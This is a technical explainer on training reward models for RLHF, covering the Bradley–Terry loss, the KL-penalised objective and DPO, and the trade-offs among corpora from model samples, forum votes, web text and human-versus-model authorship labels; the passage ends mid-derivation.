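# Training a reward model from a fixed set of labelled examples, and what comparison-only labels do to the policy

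## How a reward model turns labels into a training signal

A reward model is a learned scorer that stands in for human judgement while another model, called the policy, is being trained. It takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, which should be higher for responses that people would judge better. For a language model, the policy is a probability distribution over possible responses to each prompt. In reinforcement learning, the policy produces responses, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. When the scores come from people's opinions, researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

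Researchers developed this procedure to save human time. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to train simulated robots and Atari-playing agents on goals that nobody could write down as a formula. Such agents need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than a person can grade. So the researchers showed people pairs of clips one or two seconds long, asked which was better, fitted a reward model to the answers and used it to grade everything else. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to the language model GPT-2. They needed 5,000 comparisons to teach it a style of writing and used 60,000 for summaries.

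Developers now use other training signals alongside preference-based reward models. Where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics, they often use the result of the check as the reward. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a last training stage for the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 that mixed checkable rewards with preference reward models. For tasks with no single correct answer, reward models that grade against a written rubric are gaining attention, according to *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026).

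### The pipeline

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes the standard sequence, which OpenAI used to build InstructGPT. OpenAI first fine-tuned GPT-3, a model trained to continue internet text, on written examples of good answers, using about 13,000 prompts. This starting model served as both the first version of the policy and the fixed reference for measuring how far the policy later moved.

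To build the labelled corpus, a team of about 40 contractors then ranked between four and nine model responses for each of some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 comparison labels, each recording which of two responses is better but not by how much. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, which gives a rough indication of how noisy the labels are.

The researchers made the reward model by replacing the last layer of the starting model. The original layer turned the network's internal state into probabilities for the next word, while the new one produced a single number. This design is still the usual one. The reward model starts with everything the language model has already learned about text, so it only needs to learn what people prefer from the labels.

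The last stage was reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts with no human labels. The policy wrote a response, the reward model scored it, and the episode ended. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy, then raised the probability of responses that had scored better than expected. A penalty for moving away from the starting model offset part of the reward.

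### From comparisons to scores

A comparison label contains no number, yet reinforcement learning needs one. The bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every response y to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that the chance of a person preferring y₁ to y₂ depends only on the difference:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

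Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A reward gap of 0 gives a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compared this to the Elo system in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

Fitting the reward model means choosing its parameters so that the labels in the corpus come out as probable as possible. Write y_w for the response the labeller preferred and y_l for the one the labeller rejected. The loss on one pair, which training tries to lower, is the cross-entropy

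−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)).

If the reward model scores the preferred response higher by 1, the loss is 0.31. If it scores the preferred response lower by 1, the loss is 1.31. The slope of the loss determines how strongly training pushes the two scores apart. It is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second, so pairs that the model orders wrongly have the most influence on it.

The labels determine the size of a reward gap only when people disagree. Suppose 100 people compare the same two responses and 73 prefer the first. The average loss is then lowest at a gap of 1, where the formula gives 73%. If all 100 agree, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so no finite gap is best. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) point out in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that real corpora typically hold only one comparison per pair, so the reward model has to infer rates of agreement from other, similar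 pairs.

Practitioners adjust the recipe in small ways. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because people still make mistakes even when one option is clearly better. Ziegler and colleagues had people pick the best of four responses and used the four-way version of the formula. Ouyang and colleagues found that shuffling all the pairs from their rankings into one dataset made the reward model overfit in a single pass, because pairs from the same prompt share responses, so they processed each prompt's pairs together.

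One property of the loss matters for everything downstream. Take any reward function and add a constant c(x) to the score of every response to prompt x, with a different constant for each prompt if you like. Then

(r(x, y_w) + c(x)) − (r(x, y_l) + c(x)) = r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l),

and neither the predicted probabilities nor the loss change. A model that gives two responses the scores 2 and 1 fits the labels exactly as well as one that gives them 102 and 101. The absolute level of the scores is therefore a matter of convention. Ouyang and colleagues shifted all scores so that the human-written demonstrations averaged zero, while Ziegler and colleagues rescaled theirs to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the starting model's responses. A single shift of this sort sets the overall average and leaves any prompt-by-prompt offsets where they were.

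### The penalised objective and its solution

With the reward model in hand, the usual aim of the reinforcement learning step is to find the policy π that makes the following as large as possible, on average over prompts:

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the expected score of the policy's responses. The second is the KL penalty, which penalises the policy for diverging from the reference model π_ref, normally the starting model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's responses. It is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they become less alike. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. In practice, the training code subtracts β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) from each response's score and maximises the result.

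Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to preserve variety in what the policy writes and to keep the policy in the region where the reward model's scores are valid. In their style tasks, the penalty also helped define the task, since they asked labellers to judge style and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations still used a penalty of this kind in 2026.

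The objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, took over from earlier work and put to new use:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1. To prove the formula, we call the right-hand side π\* and rearrange the objective for a single prompt into −β · KL(π ‖ π\*) + β · log Z(x). The last term does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are equal, so the best policy is π\*.

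The best policy reweights the reference model's probability for each response by the exponential of the response's score divided by β. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give either of two responses, and the first scores higher by 1. With β = 1, the best policy makes the first more likely by a factor of e, or about 2.7, which is a 73% to 27% split. The Bradley–Terry model predicts the same split for the labellers. With β = 0.1, the factor is e^10, or about 22,000, and the second response almost never appears. If the reference model makes one response a million times less likely than another, that response needs a score nearly 14β higher to become equally likely under the best policy.

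Adding a constant c(x) to every reward for a prompt again leaves the policy unchanged, because exp(c(x)/β) multiplies both Z(x) and every response's weight, so it cancels. But doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. The policy therefore depends exponentially on the sizes of the gaps between scores, although the labels behind those scores recorded only the order of the responses.

PPO moves a neural network towards this solution in small steps, using a finite number of sampled responses, and may stop well short of it. The formula describes the target of training, so it is useful for working out what a flawed reward model would do to a policy that optimised it well.

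### What "off-policy" means for a reward model

RLHF involves two sets of responses that are easy to confuse. During reinforcement learning, the policy is scored on responses it has just written, which are called on-policy because they come from the current policy. The reward model, however, learned from responses collected earlier, and if that corpus is fixed, it becomes more out of date with every policy update. Researchers who call RLHF online or on-policy usually mean only the policy's own samples. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) stress in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* that the reward model in the online methods they studied was trained on the same fixed pairs that offline methods use.

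In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) point out that fitting the reward model finds the parameters with the lowest loss on pairs from the starting model, while each policy update needs the parameters with the lowest loss on pairs from the current policy. The two sets of parameters generally coincide only at the first update, and even unlimited labels on pairs from the starting model would not remove the difference. The argument assumes that the reward model cannot represent human judgement exactly. A reward model with limited capacity fits best where its training examples are dense, and the policy moves away from there as it trains. The assumption seems safe for human preferences, but it does not determine how large the errors are. Measuring them requires experiments with frozen reward models, which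 developers do not update while the policy trains.

Corpora differ in how far off-policy they are when training starts. Most of the InstructGPT comparisons came from the supervised models, so they began close to on-policy and became less so as the policy changed. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) compared summaries from several sources, including the current policy and the human-written reference summaries. For their dialogue experiments, Rafailov and colleagues used a public corpus of 170,000 conversations whose responses came from an unknown large model. Such data are off-policy from the first update. The direct remedy is to keep collecting labels on the policy's current outputs. Ziegler and colleagues did this in some runs, refitting the reward model 19 times, which made training much more complicated.

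Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, does away with the separate scorer. They turned the solution above around to express the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x).

The awkward quantity Z(x) is the same for every response to a prompt, so it is one of those per-prompt constants that the Bradley–Terry loss ignores. Substituting the expression into that loss leaves

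−log σ(β · log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β · log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x))),

which contains only the policy and the reference model. Training can now adjust the policy directly on the labelled pairs, with no reward model to fit and no responses to sample.

DPO and RLHF with a fixed corpus thus start from the same labels and, in theory, pursue the same objective. RLHF uses the off-policy data to train a reward model, which then scores new text, though those scores may be wrong. Standard DPO trains the policy directly on the off-policy data and never scores new text, so the policy gets no feedback on the responses it has become more likely to produce. Lambert reports that researchers often attribute DPO's apparently lower performance ceiling to this reliance on completions from earlier or other models, and that DPO variants that sample fresh responses ease the problem.

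### Order and size

Labels differ in two ways that people often conflate. A label can concern a single response or a pair, and it can be ordinal or cardinal. Economists call a scale ordinal if only the ranking carries meaning, and cardinal if the distances do too. All four combinations are possible.

| | Order only | Size |
|---|---|---|
| One response | A rating from 1 to 5 | A score in units that mean the same everywhere on the scale |
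| Two responses | "A is better", or "A is much better" | The price a person would pay to get A instead of B |

A five-point rating ranks responses, but the step from 1 to 2 isn't necessarily as large as the step from 4 to 5. The values 1, 2, 3, 10 and 50 would give the same ranking. Whitfill and Slocum make this objection to basic rating scales. It also applies to graded comparisons such as "much better", which give an order but not the size of each step. The price in the bottom right of the table comes from their own proposal. They asked people how much they would pay to replace one response with another, so that an improvement worth $5 counts as much as five improvements worth $1. As they state, this assumes that a dollar is worth the same to a person whatever else happens. Their labellers also didn't actually pay the prices they named.

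To use such prices, Whitfill and Slocum replace the cross-entropy with a squared error. If w is the price of moving from y to y′, the loss on the pair is

(r(x, y′) − r(x, y) − w)².

A per-prompt constant cancels here, as it does in the Bradley–Terry loss, so a label on a pair doesn't fix the level of the scores, even if it records the size of the preference. The optimal policy doesn't depend on that level, but it does depend on the gaps between scores. A price gives the gap directly, while a reward model trained only on comparisons estimates it from how consistently people choose one response over the other, which may have little to do with how much the difference matters to them. Lambert notes that even when labellers record a strength of preference, the most common practice is to reduce the label to "chosen" and "rejected" before training.

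## Choosing the corpus: whose text is labelled

A developer first has to decide whose writing to label, whatever form the labels take. Researchers have tried four main kinds of fixed corpus, which differ in how closely the texts resemble what the policy will write and in what a label means.

| Corpus | Who wrote the texts | What the label records | Distance from the policy's writing | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
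| Samples from the starting model | The first version of the policy | Which response a labeller preferred | Small at first, then growing | High, and due again for each new model |
| Samples from other models | Various language models | Which response a person or a model preferred | Moderate, often unknown | Low if the corpus is public or a model does the labelling |
| Ranked human text | Forum users and wiki editors | Votes, accepted answers, reversed edits | Large | Almost nothing per label |
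| Raw web text | Anyone who publishes online | Which passage really came next | Large, and seldom in the form of a request and a response | Almost nothing |

Some corpora mix the rows, for instance by pairing a person's text with a model's.

### Samples from language models

Labelling the starting model's own samples gives the closest match, and this is mostly what OpenAI did for InstructGPT. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of the RLHF textbook, Lambert describes developers' working assumption that the best texts come from a recent version of the model in training, or at least from the same family of models. Each model has its own writing patterns, so labels on text from a closely related model should apply better to the responses that training later favours. But Lambert also calls the need for such data "not well documented". Public support for it is mostly indirect and comes from reports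 on early Claude models and on Llama 2, which describe several rounds of RLHF as useful.

Such a corpus is expensive and becomes outdated. Lambert estimates that a smaller contract with a data vendor costs about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over about six weeks, and expects buyers to discard more of the early batches than the later ones. Teams have to book labellers for mathematics and code weeks ahead, so they can't wait until the model is ready to book them.

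Public corpora of other models' responses avoid most of this expense. *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates what ten of them would have cost if GPT-4o had written and judged every response. For about 849,000 pairs, the writing would have cost $3,700 and the judging $2,000, together less than a cent per pair. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) estimates a cost of $0.10 to $0.70 for each pair labelled by its human annotators, some of whom were unpaid authors.

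Cheap labels are often poor. Liu and colleagues gathered 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources. Adding 12 million of these, unchecked, to a small high-quality set did not improve the reward model. Training on all the popular public corpora at once gave an average benchmark score of 68.9, slightly below the 69.4 from the best single corpus.

Checking the labels helped. People labelled a core set using search engines and language models. Language models then labelled further pairs after being shown similar human-labelled examples, and the researchers concentrated on the kinds of pair that the current reward model got wrong. For the bulk of the data, they kept pairs whose labels agreed with the reward models trained so far and had language models judge many of the others. This left 26 million pairs. A reward model with 8 billion parameters trained on them averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks,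 against 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which was almost nine times as large. Adding pairs from the rejected 14 million with their labels reversed raised the average to 88.6, which implies that many of the original labels must have been wrong.

The gain required more than human labour. In a smaller test, annotators improved the reward model by 0.4 points when they saw only the conversation and the two responses, and by 3.2 points when they also had written guidance for each pair and tools for checking facts and code.

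The curated corpus also worked in reinforcement learning, although the policy had written none of it. Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B against several frozen reward models and averaged its scores on four chat benchmarks. The policy scored 33.2 after supervised fine-tuning. Training against the reward model built from the curated corpus raised the score to 40.9, while training against two older reward models gave 34.4 and 31.6. The training prompts came from the same pool as the preference data, which probably helped the new reward model.

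Ordinary chatbot use is another source of labels. *WildReward* (2026) describes reward models trained on feedback in real user conversations instead of annotated pairs. These models match or beat conventional reward models on standard benchmarks.

### Forum votes and wiki edits

Forums and wikis hold millions of judgements that nobody has to commission. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, an early Anthropic paper, turned them into comparison labels on a large scale:

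- From the question-and-answer site StackExchange, they took 5.8 million pairs of answers. An answer's score was log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded, plus 1 if the questioner had accepted it. Two answers with 8 and 10 upvotes both score 3, so they form no pair.
- From Reddit, they took 1.1 million pairs of comment threads that differed only in the last comment, and preferred the one with more upvotes.
- From Wikipedia, they took 1.4 million pairs of page sections before and after an editor undid suspected vandalism, and preferred the restored version.

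These labels mean different things, because readers vote for answers they approve of, for whatever reason, while editors reverse changes they think are malicious or worthless.

A reward model's accuracy depends on which forum its training pairs come from. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained the same 7-billion-parameter model separately on 800,000 pairs from each of three sites. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better of two responses, the model trained on StackExchange scored 84.4%, compared with 77.0% for Reddit and 69.0% for Quora. Training only on pairs from StackExchange's mathematics board gave 83.3%, and the resulting model predicted chatbot users' votes as well as the one trained on the whole site. This suggests that a reward model can learn preferences that apply to the policy's subject matter even when its training text is about something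 very different.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the size of the vote margin mattered. They sorted pairs by the difference in net votes, from 1–2 up to 11 or more, and trained on each group separately. Models trained on the narrowest margins scored lower than the others on RewardBench (79.9% against about 85%) but highest on RM-Bench, and the researchers concluded that the margin made no difference. The experiment used the margin only to select pairs. The reward models were still trained only on which answer had won, so the result doesn't show whether they could learn from the margin itself. Vote counts would be a doubtful cardinal label anyway, since they depend on how many people read the page.

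### A large old corpus first, a small fresh one after

It makes sense to train on forum text first and then on labelled samples from the policy, because forum text is plentiful but unlike the policy's output, and labels on the policy's own samples are scarce. The reward model starts as a language model and is trained with the usual comparison loss on the large, older forum corpus, then on the small set of new labels. It learns to compare texts in the first stage, so the second stage needs fewer labels to adjust its standards to the task.

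Askell and colleagues called the first stage "preference model pretraining". They tested it by fine-tuning on summary comparisons, common-sense completions and five sets of ethical questions. With only 500 pairs for fine-tuning, pretraining clearly improved accuracy for models above about a billion parameters. At 5,000 pairs, the benefit was smaller. The pretraining loss had to include a term for predicting the text of the better response, as in ordinary language modelling. Without that term, models typically did worse than they did with no preference model pretraining.

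They also compared two formats for the pretraining labels. In the ranked format, the model learns that text A beats text B. In the binary format, each such pair becomes two comparisons: A tagged as good beats A tagged as bad, and B tagged as bad beats B tagged as good. The model therefore judges each text by itself instead of placing it on a common scale. Binary pretraining gave about 5 points higher accuracy than ranked pretraining after fine-tuning on 500 pairs, and 2 points higher after 5,000. The researchers suggested that ranked pretraining teaches the model an order it may have to unlearn for the new task, and an experiment on synthetic data supported this. If so, more detailed labels on the old corpus can hurt accuracy when the new task orders texts differently.

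Wang and colleagues scaled the idea up to 15 million StackExchange pairs and models of up to 72 billion parameters. They say they follow the binary approach, but they trained on ordinary pairs, which Askell and colleagues would call ranked, so the earlier finding remains untested at this scale. At every model size, more data made the reward model better at catching polished answers with planted errors. On questions with checkable answers, more data kept improving the largest model but didn't help the smallest. More data didn't help models of any size on tests of subjective preference. The researchers attributed part of this to style, because length came to matter less to the reward model's scores, while many of the people and models that labelled the tests favoured longer answers. But even after controlling for length and formatting, results on these tests didn't improve with more data.

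The second stage, fine-tuning, still mattered. A 72-billion-parameter reward model fine-tuned on 7,000 pairs scored 64.8% against chatbot users' votes without forum pretraining and 66.7% with it. One fine-tuned on 800,000 pairs scored 68.1% without forum pretraining.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned two reward models on the same in-house labels, one with the forum pretraining and one without, and used each to train a policy with reinforcement learning. The policy trained with the forum-pretrained reward model scored higher on all five in-house tests. It scored 64.5 on code, compared with 56.6 for the other policy, and about 5 points higher on both instruction following and creative writing, but only 2 points higher on mathematics and 1 on open question answering.

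The first corpus can be written by language models instead of people. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced POLAR, which uses samples from many language models and labels that require no human annotation. The scorer takes a prompt and two responses, and learns to give a higher score when the same model wrote both. In the second stage, people rank three responses to each prompt, and the scorer learns to rate the best response as more similar to the second-best than to the worst. During reinforcement learning, it scores each response by its similarity to a good reference answer. Training against this score raised Llama-3.1-8B's average over 20 benchmarks from 47.4% to 56.3%. A drawback is that every prompt needs a reference answer, which also gives the scorer information that an ordinary reward model lacks.

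Most of these second-stage corpora were public or in-house sets, not fresh samples from the policy. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) came closer to the full recipe, using models that handle images. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, they first trained a scorer to prefer web captions to altered versions of them, then retrained it on the policy's own outputs, which an automatic checker had labelled. Retraining reduced invented content in captions by 5.1 points on a standard measure, but the scorer did worse on every reward benchmark.

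### Web text without a labeller

Fan and colleagues went further and dispensed with judgements of quality altogether. Their reward model learns from web pages about mathematics, on the assumption that the true continuation of a text is better than a continuation taken from elsewhere. Training proceeds as follows:

1. Join the documents into one long stream and cut it into passages of 1,536 tokens (words or parts of words).
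2. Split each passage into a prefix of 512 tokens, which serves as the prompt, and a continuation of 1,024.
3. Take a batch of B passages and score every prefix with every continuation in the batch.
4. For each prefix, treat its own continuation as preferred to the other B − 1, and apply the Bradley–Terry loss to all these pairs. A batch of 32 yields 32 × 31 = 992 comparisons.
5. Add a small penalty on the square of every score. The Bradley–Terry loss ignores the level of the scores, so without this term they can drift.

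Training used 11 million tokens in total, or roughly 7,200 passages. The "wrong" continuations often came from the same web page as the prefix, because the passages were consecutive pieces of the text stream. This seems to matter, because rejecting a passage on another subject is too easy to teach the model much. When the researchers cut only at the ends of sentences, which had the side effect of filling batches with unrelated passages, the gain on the benchmark RewardBench 2 fell from 7.7 points to 0.8.

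With the better split, accuracy rose by 16.1 points on mathematics and 5.4 on safety, a subject the corpus did not cover. Accuracy was still low. The 3-billion-parameter Llama model reached 36.2%, while a Skywork model of the same size, trained on curated pairs, reached 74.7%.

Fan and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two policies on two sets of mathematics problems, and reported the best of five passes through the data for each run. On the harder set, MATH, the smaller policy rose from 26.8% to 42.0% with the scorer trained on web text, about the same as the 41.9% it reached with a Skywork reward model. But it also reached 39.9% with an untrained scorer, a language model with a random final layer, so learning from web text accounts for about 2 of the 15 points. The larger policy went from 42.3% to 43.7%, against 42.8% with the untrained scorer and 46.5% with the best Skywork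 model. The trained scorer beat the untrained one in all four comparisons, so training on web text did help, though not much.

### Measuring the distance between corpus and policy

A simple check uses the policy's own probabilities. Take the prompts in the corpus, sample responses from the policy π, and compare the average log-probability it gives to them with the average it gives to the corpus responses. Write μ for the distribution that produced the corpus. The gap is

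G = E_{y∼π}[log π(y|x)] − E_{y∼μ}[log π(y|x)].

A large gap means the policy would rarely generate what the corpus contains. Dividing each log-probability by the number of tokens helps keep long responses from dominating.

A small gap is less informative. Expanding the definition gives

G = KL(μ ‖ π) + H(μ) − H(π),

where H is the entropy, a measure of how varied a distribution is. Suppose the policy gives responses A and B half the time each, while the corpus contains only A. Every response in either set then has log-probability log 0.5, and the gap is zero. Yet the reward model has never seen half of what the policy writes.

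The divergence in the other direction, KL(π ‖ μ), detects this because it is large when the policy often produces responses that are rare in the corpus, where the reward model has to extrapolate. If the starting model generated the corpus, then μ is the reference model, and the code for the KL penalty already computes this quantity. If another model generated it, a developer with access to that model's probabilities can do the same calculation.

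For human text, μ is unknown. One way to estimate the divergence is to train a classifier to tell policy samples from corpus responses, using equal numbers of each. Its log-odds estimate log(π/μ), and their average over policy samples estimates the divergence. If the classifier is nearly always right, as it may well be when separating forum posts from chatbot answers, the estimate is unreliable and shows only that the two distributions are far apart. POLAR's pretrained scorer is related to this classifier. Dou and colleagues derive the scorer from the link between reward and the log-ratio of two policies, and describe its output as a measure of the difference between those policies.

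These distances are useful for deciding which of the policy's responses most need new labels, but they don't measure the reward model's error. The mathematics board's text was far from general conversation, yet a reward model trained on it still judged general conversation well.

### What speaks for each kind

Labelling samples from the starting model has a strong argument in its favour in principle, because the labels bear on mistakes the policy actually makes. The experiments above don't measure the size of this benefit, since neither Liu and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues varied only the model that wrote the texts. Other models' samples have the best published results for their price, provided that someone checks the labels. A team with little money would do well to start with those samples and spend its budget on labelling its own policy's responses.

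Forum votes record the choices of many people and are most useful as a first stage, especially for judging technical accuracy and spotting flawed answers. They are a weak guide to taste. Raw web text suits subjects that have no labelled corpus, but so far it has produced much weaker reward models than curated comparisons have.

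## Human writing labelled against model outputs

A developer can create comparisons without labellers by pairing each human text with a model's response to the same prompt and marking the human text as better. Forum answers, published articles and demonstrations bought for supervised fine-tuning can serve as the preferred texts, and the model can generate any number of rejected responses. The label records who wrote the text, so it reflects quality only if people write better than the model.

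### What the reward model learns

Suppose human texts for a prompt x come from a distribution p_h(y|x) and model texts from p_m(y|x). Two particular texts, y₁ and y₂, can meet in the corpus in two ways. Either a person wrote y₁ and the model wrote y₂, or the other way round. The human text always wins, so y₁ wins this share of the meetings:

p_h(y₁) · p_m(y₂) / [p_h(y₁) · p_m(y₂) + p_h(y₂) · p_m(y₁)].

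The Bradley–Terry loss on the pair is lowest when σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)) equals that share. Solving for the gap gives

r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = log(p_h(y₁) / p_m(y₁)) − log(p_h(y₂) / p_m(y₂)),

and one function satisfies this for every pair at once:

r(x, y) = log(p_h(y|x) / p_m(y|x)) + c(x).

The term c(x) is the usual constant for each prompt. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) proves the result with a stronger "teacher" model in place of the human writers. The proof assumes that both sources give every response nonzero probability and that the reward model can represent any function.

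The score is high for texts that people write much more often than the model does. The formula has no term for quality, so a correct answer earns no extra reward if people and the model give correct answers equally often. The score is the same log-ratio that a classifier estimates when a developer measures the distance between a corpus and the policy, but here reinforcement learning uses it as the reward.

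Real corpora don't determine the ratio well. A long response almost never appears twice, let alone from both sources, so labels on the same pair never disagree. The size of the gaps between scores therefore depends partly on when training stops. The easiest clues to authorship, such as length, formatting or an ending cut off mid-sentence, may also dominate the score. A developer can check for this by scoring pairs in which people wrote both texts.

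### What the policy does with the score

With p_m as the reference model, the penalised objective has the solution

π(y|x) = p_m(y|x) · (p_h(y|x) / p_m(y|x))^(1/β) / Z(x).

At β = 1, p_m cancels and the best policy is p_h, which imitates human text exactly. When β is above 1, the best policy lies between p_m and p_h. When β is below 1, it overshoots p_h and exaggerates the features that mark a text as human.

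If a trait such as a personal anecdote appears in 60% of human texts and 20% of model texts, its odds are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 in human texts and 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 in model texts, a ratio of 6. When texts with and without the trait are otherwise alike, its odds under the best policy are 0.25 × 6^(1/β). The table shows the same calculation for two other traits, also with invented frequencies.

| Trait | Human texts | Model texts | Policy at β = 1 | Policy at β = 0.5 | Policy at β = 0.2 |
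|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal anecdote | 60% | 20% | 60% | 90% | over 99.9% |
| Spelling mistake | 5% | 0.5% | 5% | 36% | 99.8% |
| Correct answer | 80% | 90% | 80% | 64% | 14% |

The spelling mistake is rare in human writing but ten times rarer in the model's, so it is strong evidence of a human author. In the last row, the model starts out more accurate than the human writers, but strongly favouring human-looking text makes it wrong most of the time.

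These figures assume the scores keep their original units. Rescaling the scores, as Ziegler and colleagues did, changes the value of β that gives plain imitation. They used β values of 0.03 and 0.1 for summarisation, so a developer who borrowed a typical setting could easily end up in the range where the policy exaggerates.

Supervised fine-tuning on human text also aims at imitation, but it penalises imperfect imitation differently from training with a reward model. With this reward and β = 1, the penalised objective equals −KL(π ‖ p_h), which penalises the policy for writing things that people wouldn't. Supervised fine-tuning minimises KL(p_h ‖ π), which penalises the policy for failing to cover everything that people do write.

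Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) illustrated the difference with a toy problem in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*. The target distribution over ten outcomes was a mixture of several bell curves, but the student could form only one. Supervised training spread the student across all the outcomes, while training against a learned scorer concentrated it on a part of the target that it could match. A small model imitating better writers may be more useful if it does a few things well than if it does everything poorly.

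### Automatic labels in Atari games

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) was an early paper to supplement ordinary comparisons with this kind of label. The agents first learned to imitate recordings of an expert player in nine games. The researchers then collected 500 pairs of short clips from each agent's early play and had an annotator compare them. In most experiments the annotator was a program that preferred the clip with the better game score.

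The 500 pairs contained 1,000 clips. The researchers matched each clip with a random clip from the expert's recordings and marked the expert's clip as better, which gave 1,000 more labels without any work from the annotator. Over a full run, the annotator supplied 6,800 labels, so the automatic ones made up about an eighth of the total.

The automatic labels raised scores in Private Eye, Hero and Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent exploring at random seldom finds any points. In Private Eye, an agent trained on comparisons without these labels had done much worse than one trained by imitation alone. In most of the other games, the labels made no significant difference.

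The automatic labels did harm in Breakout. The expert averaged only 38 points and never used the best tactic, which is to tunnel through the wall and bounce the ball along behind it. The agent still averaged 85 points with these labels, presumably because the other comparisons reflected the real score and let it improve on the expert. An agent trained directly on the game score reached 310.

Weak demonstrations didn't always hurt. The expert lost at Pong by an average of 8 points, yet the agent trained with automatic labels won by 19. One likely reason is that the automatic labels involved only the agent's earliest clips, when the expert may well have been the better player. A corpus with only authorship labels has no other comparisons to correct them once the policy writes better than the humans.

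### Whether human text is better

Ziegler and colleagues' work on summaries directly tests the assumption that human writing is better than model outputs, because both of their datasets came with human-written reference summaries. For 1,024 texts from each dataset, three labellers chose between the reference and a summary by the trained policy. The majority preferred the policy's summary 96% of the time on TL;DR, a collection of Reddit posts, and 84% of the time on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. If the researchers had marked every human summary as better, they would have contradicted the majority of their labellers on nearly every Reddit post.

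The labellers' preference for the policy's summaries over the human ones doesn't show that the policy wrote well. It copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on TL;DR and 98% of the time on the news articles. The labellers also preferred the source's first three sentences to the human summary, by 97% to 3% on TL;DR and 89% to 11% on the news articles, and even slightly preferred them to the policy's output. The labellers had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but not copying. A copied sentence is quick to check and almost always accurate, so labellers who worked quickly probably rewarded copying. The researchers concluded that the labellers had not judged the quality they were meant to judge.

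Labelling each summary as human or model-written would have discouraged the policy from copying the post's opening words. Only 0.6% of the human TL;DR summaries begin with the first three words of the post, compared with 28.3% of the policy's, so copying them is a strong sign that a model wrote the summary.

Imitating human summaries led to factual errors, though. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset for accuracy. The copying policy was accurate on 26 Reddit posts and 29 news articles. A model fine-tuned on the human summaries was accurate on only 8 Reddit posts and 19 news articles, because it paraphrased as people do but mixed up names and facts. Rewarding a policy for looking human could encourage the same errors.

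The assumption looks safer when the human writers are selected for skill. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) used about 40,000 poems from the Poetry Foundation's website as preferred texts, each paired with a prompt that GPT-5 had written from the poem. GPT-5 then compared 256 held-out poems with a model's attempts at the same prompts. The 7-billion-parameter starting model won 1.2% of these comparisons, and the trained policy won 25%. GPT-5 therefore usually preferred the human poems, but neither this test nor the one on summaries used expert human readers.

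The preferred texts can also come from a source that is always right. In a second task, the model had to combine four numbers to make 24. GPT-5 supplied the example solutions, and the researchers dropped every puzzle it failed to solve, so a correct answer was a perfect sign of expert authorship. A 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained to pass for the expert solved 54.4% of new puzzles, close to the 57.7% of a policy rewarded by a program that checked the answers. Supervised fine-tuning on the same solutions gave 40.7%. Authorship labels can therefore teach correctness, provided someone has made sure the preferred texts are correct.

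### A fixed discriminator and a retrained one

A discriminator is a scorer that learns to tell two sources of text apart. A developer can freeze it or keep training it on new samples from the policy. These samples need no labeller, since the developer already knows they came from the policy.

Retraining the discriminator changes the ideal score to log(p_h/π) plus a constant, because the rejected texts now come from the current policy π. In the anecdote example, a frozen discriminator scores a text with an anecdote log 6 (1.79) higher than one without, however many anecdotes the policy writes. A fully retrained discriminator gives no bonus when 60% of the policy's outputs contain anecdotes, and scores texts with anecdotes 1.79 lower when 90% do.

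A KL penalty towards the starting model still has an effect. If the policy and the retrained discriminator come to rest, the solution above, with π in place of p_m inside the ratio, rearranges to
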